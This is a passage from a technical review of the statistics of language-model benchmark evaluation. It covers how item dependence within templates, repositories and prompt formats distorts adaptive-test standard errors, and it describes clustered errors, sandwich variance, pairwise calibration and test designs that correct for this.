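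The spread of the errors suggests another cause. A normally distributed template effect would enlarge the errors of all models, but the last two columns of the table would still agree. On every benchmark except TruthfulQA, the actual spread is much larger, so a minority of models must have very large errors. These may be unusually weak or strong models for which the bank has few suitable items. Some tests may also have reached the 500-item limit before the nominal error fell to 0.1. Dependence could produce the same pattern if it affected only a few models, such as those trained on part of a benchmark.

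The choice of response model also affects when the test stops. Without the guessing parameter, WinoGrande tests needed 198 items instead of 70 to reach the same nominal error, and the average error was 0.121. At least one of the two models must therefore give a wrong estimate of how much information the items provide. Errors in the item parameters would have a similar effect even under perfect local independence, because choosing the items with the highest estimated discriminations tends to select items whose discriminations are overestimated.

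The estimated discriminations are high, but that alone doesn't show that dependence inflated them. A nominal error of 0.1 requires 100 units of information, so if every HellaSwag test reached the target, its items supplied at least 2.4 units each on average. In the two-parameter model, an item needs a discrimination of at least 3.1 to supply that much, while the highest value in the medical bank is 1.52. But discrimination depends on the unit of ability, which is the standard deviation of the calibration pool. The leaderboard includes everything from near-random to highly capable models, so one unit there may represent a much larger difference in ability than it does among medical students.

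The measurements suggest that dependence is not the main explanation for the errors. TruthfulQA has the largest share of strongly dependent pairs but the smallest error, while GSM8K has the smallest share and one of the largest errors. But these shares describe the whole bank, and the adaptive tests use only part of it. On average, two models' HellaSwag tests had 11% of their items in common. If each test drew 41 items at random from the same pool, that overlap would imply a pool of about 360 of the 5,600 items. Dependence among those few hundred items could be much stronger or weaker than in the bank as a whole. To find out, an analyst would have to compute residual correlations for the items that ATLAS selects together.

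Tests on single subjects from MMLU came closer to their nominal errors. With a target standard error of 0.3, normally distributed errors would average 0.24 in absolute value. Li and colleagues report 0.235 for anatomy, 0.240 for high-school macroeconomics and 0.244 for clinical knowledge, from tests of 10 to 20 items. Most other subjects had smaller errors, partly because their item banks are so small that the test includes many of the items used to compute the reference score. If these short tests contained many dependent items, at least some subjects should have shown errors well above 0.24.

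Newer models are a separate source of error. On ARC, Li and colleagues calibrated the items on models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The average error rose from 0.084 to 0.126 at a target of 0.1. The nominal standard error has no term for changes in item difficulty for new models, so it can't reflect this loss of accuracy.

### Accuracy of the other systems

The medical study compared adaptive and whole-bank estimates for 38 language models. The adaptive tests used 37 items on average, and the two estimates correlated at 0.988. They typically differed by 0.150, half the nominal error of 0.3. Dependence can't explain so small a difference, since it would make the estimates differ more.

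The adaptive tests also ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the whole bank did. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* attributes this to clear gaps between the models, but its results include several pairs of adjacent models whose abilities differ by 0.01 or less. Independent errors of 0.15 would reverse such a pair nearly half the time. The match is therefore surprisingly good however the errors are explained, and it is weak evidence that the nominal error is accurate.

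Hofmann and colleagues checked Fluid Benchmarking against a different kind of reference, a model's rank on a second benchmark that tests a similar capability. They predicted that rank from the model's estimated ability on the first benchmark. This is a useful check for redundancy, because an advantage on one template shouldn't carry over to a different benchmark. With 10 items per benchmark, the predicted rank was off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for an earlier selection method. With 50 items, the figures were 8.8 and 15.2. Adaptive selection didn't ruin the estimates, but five times as many items improved them only slightly. Either a shared effect or real differences between what the two benchmarks measure could have kept the error from falling further.

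Scores also fluctuated much less from one training checkpoint to the next. This is weak evidence about dependence, because successive checkpoints of one model probably share most of their strengths and weaknesses on particular templates. The estimates could therefore follow a smooth curve and all be wrong by a similar amount.

The production study shows what a single ability can miss. It measured how far each method's estimate of the pass rate was from the result of a full run, in percentage points:

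| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| Adaptive, one ability (Rasch) | 2.92 | 1.37 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 |

With 100 questions, the Rasch version was hardly better than random sampling, while the version with several abilities reduced the error by a third. This suggests that results within groups of questions are correlated in ways that one ability does not capture. Better selection may account for only part of the gain, because the model with several abilities also better predicts answers to the questions that the test skipped. The result may not apply to other settings, since Hofmann and colleagues got worse results on public benchmarks with several abilities than with one.

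The adaptive ranker in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* computes its confidence in each pair from nominal standard errors, so ignored dependence should make it overconfident. In practice it was cautious, leaving 51% of pairs as ties, compared with 26% when ranking on all the data, and 99% of the pairs it did order agreed with the full results. Its noise parameter may help, because the method estimates it from the scatter of actual scores around predicted ones, which includes lasting deviations of particular language models on particular items. Many of the ordered pairs may also have been far enough apart that a moderately understated standard error made no difference.

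### Checking for dependence in adaptive records

An evaluator who runs an adaptive system for a long time collects many answers, but these are a poor basis for detecting dependence because, as Mislevy notes, each test-taker answers only a small part of the bank and each item goes only to test-takers in a narrow range of ability. In the two-item example above, every model that receives the hard item has solved the first one, so the first answer does not vary among these models and its correlation with the second cannot be computed.

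The number of usable answers also differs greatly between pairs of items. Mislevy simulated adaptive tests with a bank of items about fatigue, and the average number of test-takers who answered both items was 22 for one pair and 12,493 for another. A correlation based on 22 independent test-takers has a sampling error of about 0.21, as large as the usual cut-off for Q3. Even a few hundred adaptive tests would be a lot for most language model benchmarks, so an evaluator would still need a set of models that answer every item.

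## Standard errors and test designs that allow for dependence

An evaluator who knows which items share a template can correct the standard error without changing the test or the response model. Improving the ability estimate also requires measuring how strong the dependence is. Avoiding the loss of precision requires choosing different items and prompt formats.

### Clustered errors for an average score

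The least demanding repair applies to a model's average score instead of its ability. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. If the n questions are independent draws, the squared standard error of the average is the variance of the scores divided by n. If they come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, Miller adds a term for questions in the same group:

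clustered variance = Var(s)/n + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions from the same group.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 passages with two questions each, and a model gets both questions right on 25 passages and both wrong on the other 25. For each of the 100 ordered pairs of questions from the same passage, the product of the two deviations from the mean score is 0.25. These products sum to 25, so the clustered variance adds 25/100² = 0.0025 to the ordinary variance, which is also about 0.0025. The standard error rises from 5.0 to 7.1 percentage points, the same as for 50 independent questions. If answers within a passage were unrelated, the products would average zero and the clustered and ordinary standard errors would be equal.

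Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on two reading benchmarks, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, which contains each mathematics question in several languages. The last column shows the result of applying the design effect to groups of average size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio | Implied correlation within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
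| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |

These correlations include the effect of shared difficulty. Most of that effect cancels when Miller compares two models, because he applies the clustered formula to the differences between their scores on the same questions.

When a model answers each question several times, Miller's rule is to average the scores for each question and then compute the standard error across those averages. If the model's solve probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average sampling variance of a single answer is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

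Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In this example, a model with greedy decoding always solves a true-or-false question if its probability of solving it at temperature 1 was above 0.5, and otherwise always fails it. The variance between questions becomes 1/4, as large as the total variance with one answer per question at temperature 1, and sampling more answers per question can no longer reduce it.

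### Tests with few groups

Clustered errors are reliable only when there are many groups, however many questions each group contains. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, raise a related objection to Miller's methods, which rely on the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the average of many independent observations is approximately normal, but newer benchmarks often have only tens or hundreds of questions. If a model answers every question on a 20-question benchmark correctly, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0. The Wilson interval, an older method for proportions, runs from 84% to 100% for the same result.

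Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with 3 to 100 questions and known true accuracies. With 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals from the usual formula contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. With grouped questions, Miller's clustered intervals also fell short in small samples, while a Bayesian method that models the groups had the right coverage at all sizes. It assumes that each group has its own accuracy, which varies around the overall accuracy A, and that a number d controls the variation. The calculation has three steps:

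1. Draw 10,000 pairs of A and d from broad prior distributions.
2. For each pair, compute the probability of the observed number of right answers in every group, and multiply these probabilities together.
3. Resample the pairs in proportion to the products. The middle 95% of the resampled values of A is the interval.

The correlation between two answers in one group is 1/(1 + d). The prior for d has a median of 0.69, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.59, so the method starts from strong dependence. The simulated data followed the same distributions as the priors, which favours the Bayesian method. The method still performed well when Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of A, but they did not change the distribution of d. The calculation takes a fraction of a second.

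Bowyer and colleagues knew of no ready-made non-Bayesian method for small samples of grouped questions. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) tests one, a Wilson interval that replaces the number of answers with the effective number and also allows for the small number of groups. Its coverage was around 95% across sample sizes. Another option is the cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole groups at random many times and recomputes the estimate each time. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free Python library that does this for repeated answers and shared passages.

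Cluster-robust standard errors have no exact minimum number of groups. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that they had correct coverage in simulations with at least 100 groups. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a common minimum of about 50. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) had only 22 tasks, so it checked its main result with a wild bootstrap, which randomly flips the signs of all of a task's residuals together. The p-value rose from 0.0002 to 0.0018, which did not change the conclusion.

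With very few groups, resampling fails completely. Qiu resampled whole templates in tests of 100 GSM-Symbolic problems, and whole repositories in tests of 40 SWE-bench tasks:

| Test | Groups | How often a nominal 95% interval contained the true score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 50 | 97% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 20 | 93% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 10 | 85% |
| SWE-bench | 8 | 91% |
| SWE-bench | 4 | 82% |
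| SWE-bench | 2 | 53% |
| SWE-bench | 1 | 0% |

A test from one repository contains no information about how much scores differ between repositories. Qiu therefore estimates the correlation from other data and multiplies the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. For GSM-Symbolic, a pilot on templates from 15 other source questions gave a correlation of 0.74. With ten templates of ten variants each, the multiplier is √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77, which raises the standard error from about 3.4 to 9.4 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 9.2 points. The widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. For SWE-bench, earlier results from ten other systems served as the pilot, and coverage was 94% to 95% even with one repository.

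The correction worked less well when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. Coverage was then 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10.

### Mixed models for several language models

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, fits one statistical model to the scores of all the language models in a comparison:

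score = language model's average + group effect + question effect + noise

The analysis treats group and question effects as random and estimates their variances. If all pairs of questions within a group are equally correlated, the estimated group variance gives the same clustered standard error for an average score as Miller's formula. The two methods can disagree when questions in some groups are much more closely linked than in others.

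Leaving out the question effect makes comparisons between models less precise. Mandujano Reyes compared six open models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. With only a subject effect, the standard error of a difference between two models was 0.0157. Adding the question effect reduced it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from direct analysis of paired differences. The fitting procedure can also estimate both variances as zero even when the data contain dependence, as happened in an early version of Mandujano Reyes's simulation.

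The group effect in the published equation is the same for all language models, so it cancels when two models are compared. To allow for template effects in the comparison, the analyst must add a random effect for each combination of language model and group. Miller's clustered formula for paired differences doesn't need this extra term because it works directly with the observed differences in each group.

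### Errors and estimates of ability

The cluster-robust or "sandwich" variance extends the same idea to ability. Robitzsch (2024), in *Pairwise Likelihood Estimation of the 2PL Model with Locally Dependent Item Responses*, recommends either this variance or resampling of whole testlets for the standard errors of ability estimates. With known item parameters, the calculation starts from the residuals. For each template t, the analyst adds up the residuals weighted by discrimination:

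G(t) = Σ a(y − P)

where the sum runs over the template's items. Then

sandwich variance = Σ G(t)² / (total information)²

where the sum runs over templates. If answers are independent, the expected value of G(t)² is the information in that template's items, and the formula gives about the same result as the nominal one. A template effect pushes a template's residuals in the same direction, which makes G(t)² larger.

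In the 40-item test with four templates of ten items, suppose a language model gets 8, 6, 4 and 2 items right. The fitted model predicts five in each, so the values of G(t) are 4.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −4.5. Their squares add up to 45, and the variance is 45/22.5² = 0.089. The standard error is 0.30, compared with the nominal 0.211.

Four templates are too few for the sandwich standard error to be accurate. The fitted ability makes the four values of G(t) sum to zero, so the formula tends to understate the error. A common correction multiplies the variance by 4/3, which gives a standard error of 0.34. Only three of the deviations are independent, so a 95% interval should extend about 3.2 standard errors (1.1 units of ability) to either side, instead of 1.96. If all the items came from one template, G would be zero and so would the sandwich error. For the same reason, the sandwich can't be used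 for a format shift that affects the whole test.

*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) applied a cluster bootstrap to a related kind of ability, which the Bradley–Terry model estimates from pairwise comparisons. The 1,200 comparisons came in 200 groups of six, and the comparisons in each group shared the same literature and four research proposals. Resampling whole groups made the intervals for four language models 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons did, which suggests a correlation of roughly 0.05 to 0.12 within groups. The ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

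Neither method changes the ability estimate, which still gives large templates too much weight. To correct that, the analyst can average the probability of a template's answers over the possible values of the template effect γ:

L(t, θ) = ∫ [product of the answer probabilities at ability θ + γ] × f(γ) dγ

where f is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The likelihood for the whole test is the product of L(t, θ) over templates, because the model assumes that template effects are independent of each other.

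In the earlier test with 37 items from one template and three single items, the ordinary estimate gives the large template 92.5% of the weight. If σ² = 0.5, integrating out γ reduces this to about 58% and lowers the standard error from 0.69 to 0.56. If all templates have the same number of similar items, integrating out γ changes the reported standard error but hardly changes the estimate.

This scoring method requires a value for σ², whereas the sandwich estimator requires only the template labels. If the analyst assumes σ² = 0.1 when it is actually 0.5, the reported error for the four-template test will be 0.264 instead of 0.412. For a uniform format shift, the analyst can add s² to the squared error, but s has to come from another study.

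### Calibration without dependent pairs

Neither scoring fix removes the distortion that dependence causes in the discriminations. Robitzsch proposes a calibration method that leaves out the affected data. It uses how often test-takers solve each item, and how often they solve both, one or neither of each pair of items. It gives pairs from the same testlet a weight of zero. The remaining pairs satisfy local independence, so the analyst doesn't have to model the dependence within testlets.

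Robitzsch simulated 12-item tests with three testlets of four items and residual correlations of up to 0.7. With 2,000 test-takers and the strongest dependence, ordinary calibration misestimated the discriminations by an average of 0.82, when their true average was 1.16. The pairwise method reduced this bias to 0.007. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true discrimination 26% of the time with ordinary calibration and 95% with the pairwise method. More test-takers didn't help ordinary calibration. With 500, its bias was almost the same and its coverage was higher, at 47%.

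If the items are independent, omitting pairs makes the estimated discriminations less precise. The standard deviation of the estimates rose by 2.7% with two items per testlet and by 10.1% with four.

On a reading test taken by 328 Austrian students, the pairwise method lowered the average discrimination from 1.24 to 0.98. One item's discrimination fell from 2.40 to 0.91. For a student with an even chance of answering that item correctly, the uncorrected estimate gives the item seven times as much information as the corrected one, though both estimates are imprecise. On a PISA reading test, the method did not change the average discrimination.

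The method requires the testlets to be known in advance. It also needs many test-takers. Robitzsch simulated no samples below 500 because the two-parameter model is unstable in small samples, so a pool of 24 language models is far too small. Robitzsch suggests a Rasch model or prior distributions for smaller samples.

The resulting discriminations also describe curves that γ has already flattened, so they suit ordinary scoring with a sandwich standard error. Before integrating γ out, an analyst would have to convert them to the discriminations of the steeper curves that apply at a fixed γ. Otherwise the analysis would apply the flattening twice.

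### Selecting items for what they add

An adaptive test can allow for dependence by ranking items by what they add to the items already asked. If the items asked so far from a template have total information J, a further item from that template with information I adds

added information = I / [(1 + Jσ²) × (1 + (J + I)σ²)]

This is the increase in the template's effective information. For an item from a new template, J = 0. With I = 0.5625 for every item, successive items from one template add the following amounts:

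| Item from the same template | Added information if σ² = 0.5 | Added information if σ² = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Second | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Tenth | 0.04 | 0.46 |

The selection rule compares items from different templates on this basis. If σ² = 0.5 and the model has an even chance of answering a second clone correctly, the rule selects an item from a new template instead as long as the model's chance on that item is below about 0.82. In the earlier bank, where clones with an inflated discrimination of 1.8 displaced unrelated items, the rule would select one clone and then switch to an unrelated item, because a second clone would add 0.32 and an unrelated item would add 0.36.

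The stopping rule must use the same values of added information, because their sum gives a standard error that includes the template effect. The sum also shows whether a target standard error can be reached. Each template can add at most 1/σ² = 2 units of information, so a standard error of 0.2, which takes 25 units, requires at least 13 templates.

A limit on the number of items per template is simpler, because it requires only labels. With at most two per template, a 40-item test has at least 20 templates, and its standard error is no more than 0.264 if σ² = 0.5. But the nominal error would still be 0.211, so a test that stops at a target standard error would stop too early. A limit can also exclude useful items. If σ² is 0.02, about the value suggested by the SWE-bench repositories, a third item from a template adds almost as much information as the first, and a limit of two would replace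 it with a less suitable one.

### Spreading a test over templates and formats

Using a fresh conversation for each item costs more when items share a passage, because the evaluator has to send the passage again with each question.

New items are generally better than repeats, and test designers face a similar choice between new templates and more variants. If a new template costs C times as much as a further variant and its answer, the best number of variants per template is √(C/(Iσ²)). With I = 0.5625, σ² = 0.5 and C = 10, this is about six. Qiu found that the average score on 40 SWE-bench tasks from two repositories was only about as precise as the average on 26 tasks drawn at random. Five tasks from each of eight repositories gave slightly less variable average scores than random selection, because an even spread prevents one repository from dominating by chance.

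A test can reduce the error from prompt formats without adding queries by giving each item one format, chosen at random from several. If a model's shifts in F formats are independent with standard deviation s, and each format gets the same number of items, the variance from formats falls from s² to s²/F. With s = 0.2, the total error of the 40-item test is 0.291 with one format, 0.254 with two and 0.220 with ten.

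A crossed design that asks each of the 40 items in all ten formats takes 400 queries, and its total error is about 0.15 if the model-by-item effect makes answers to the same item correlate at 0.36. Spreading 400 different items over the ten formats would give an error of 0.09. Crossing is worth the extra queries when the evaluator wants to measure s or has no more items.

Randomising formats complicates calibration because a format can make some items harder for all models. Calibrating each item in ten formats with 24 models takes 240 answers per item. If the evaluator instead uses one difficulty per item across all formats, and format changes shift item difficulties by a standard deviation of 0.3, the error in ability over 40 items is about 0.3/√40 = 0.05. On a fixed test, this error is the same for all models that receive the same combinations of items and formats, but on an adaptive test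 it differs between models.

The order of answer options is one of the easiest parts of a format to vary. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which LLaMA-30B chose option A 34.6% of the time and option D 15.8% of the time on a balanced set of questions. An evaluator can put the right answer in each position equally often without extra sampling. Didenko and colleagues also cite a study of language model judges by Wang and colleagues, which replaced three of six repeated samples with samples in a different order. Agreement with the reference judgements rose slightly, from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT, with the same total number of samples.

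Didenko and colleagues gave 11 models the same questions about cultural values in two languages and at two temperatures, and made other changes, such as to the topic and the role assigned to the model. Scores could move by more than 20% of the scale across these changes, but the ranking of the models remained largely stable. The questions have no right answers, so the result may not carry over to tests of ability.

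### Two tests of the same model

An evaluator can check the nominal standard error by giving the same model two adaptive tests that share no templates and use different formats. If the nominal errors are right, the difference between the two ability estimates has variance SE₁² + SE₂². With a nominal error of 0.211 on each test, the difference should have a standard deviation of 0.30.

Suppose that each test has four templates with σ² = 0.5 and one format with s = 0.2. The true error of each estimate is then 0.46, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.65. One model is still not enough for a reliable check, because its two estimates would differ significantly only about 37% of the time. With more models, the evaluator can proceed as follows:

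1. Give both tests to about 20 unrelated models.
2. Subtract the average difference between the tests from each model's difference. This removes any shift common to all models, such as one format being harder than the other.
3. Square each remaining difference, divide it by SE₁² + SE₂², add up the results and divide by the number of models minus one.

The result should be close to 1 if the nominal errors are right, and with 20 models it would then exceed about 1.6 by chance only 5% of the time. In this example the expected value is 4.7, so the check would almost certainly detect the problem. Multiplying the nominal errors by √4.7 = 2.2 would correct them. With σ² = 0.1 and s = 0.05, the expected value is 1.6, and the check would detect the excess only about half the time with 20 models.

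The check doubles the number of queries, but averaging the two estimates reduces the error from 0.46 to 0.32 in the example. To find out whether templates or formats are responsible, the evaluator can repeat the comparison with the format held constant. Neither version detects an error that both tests share, such as an advantage from training on the entire item bank.

### Requirements and use on language models

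Most of the experience with these repairs on language models comes from average scores. The methods for ability estimates and adaptive tests have had much less use:

| Repair | What the evaluator must know in advance | Use on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwich error or cluster bootstrap | Which items belong together | Bradley–Terry abilities, and ability estimates with repeats grouped by item |
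| Scoring with the template effect integrated out | Groups and σ² | A testlet model for language models as graders |
| Pairwise calibration | Groups | None found; Robitzsch's real data come from students |
| Selection by added information | Groups and σ² | None found |
| Limit on items per template | Groups | Absent from the five adaptive systems described earlier |
| Several formats in one test | Item difficulties that hold across formats | PromptEval, for average scores |
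| Two tests with different templates and formats | Groups, and at least two formats | None found |

Every repair except using several formats requires group labels. These are easy to record when a program generates the items, but many public benchmarks don't include them. An evaluator who has labels but no estimate of σ² can still limit the number of items per template and report a sandwich error, if the test covers enough templates.
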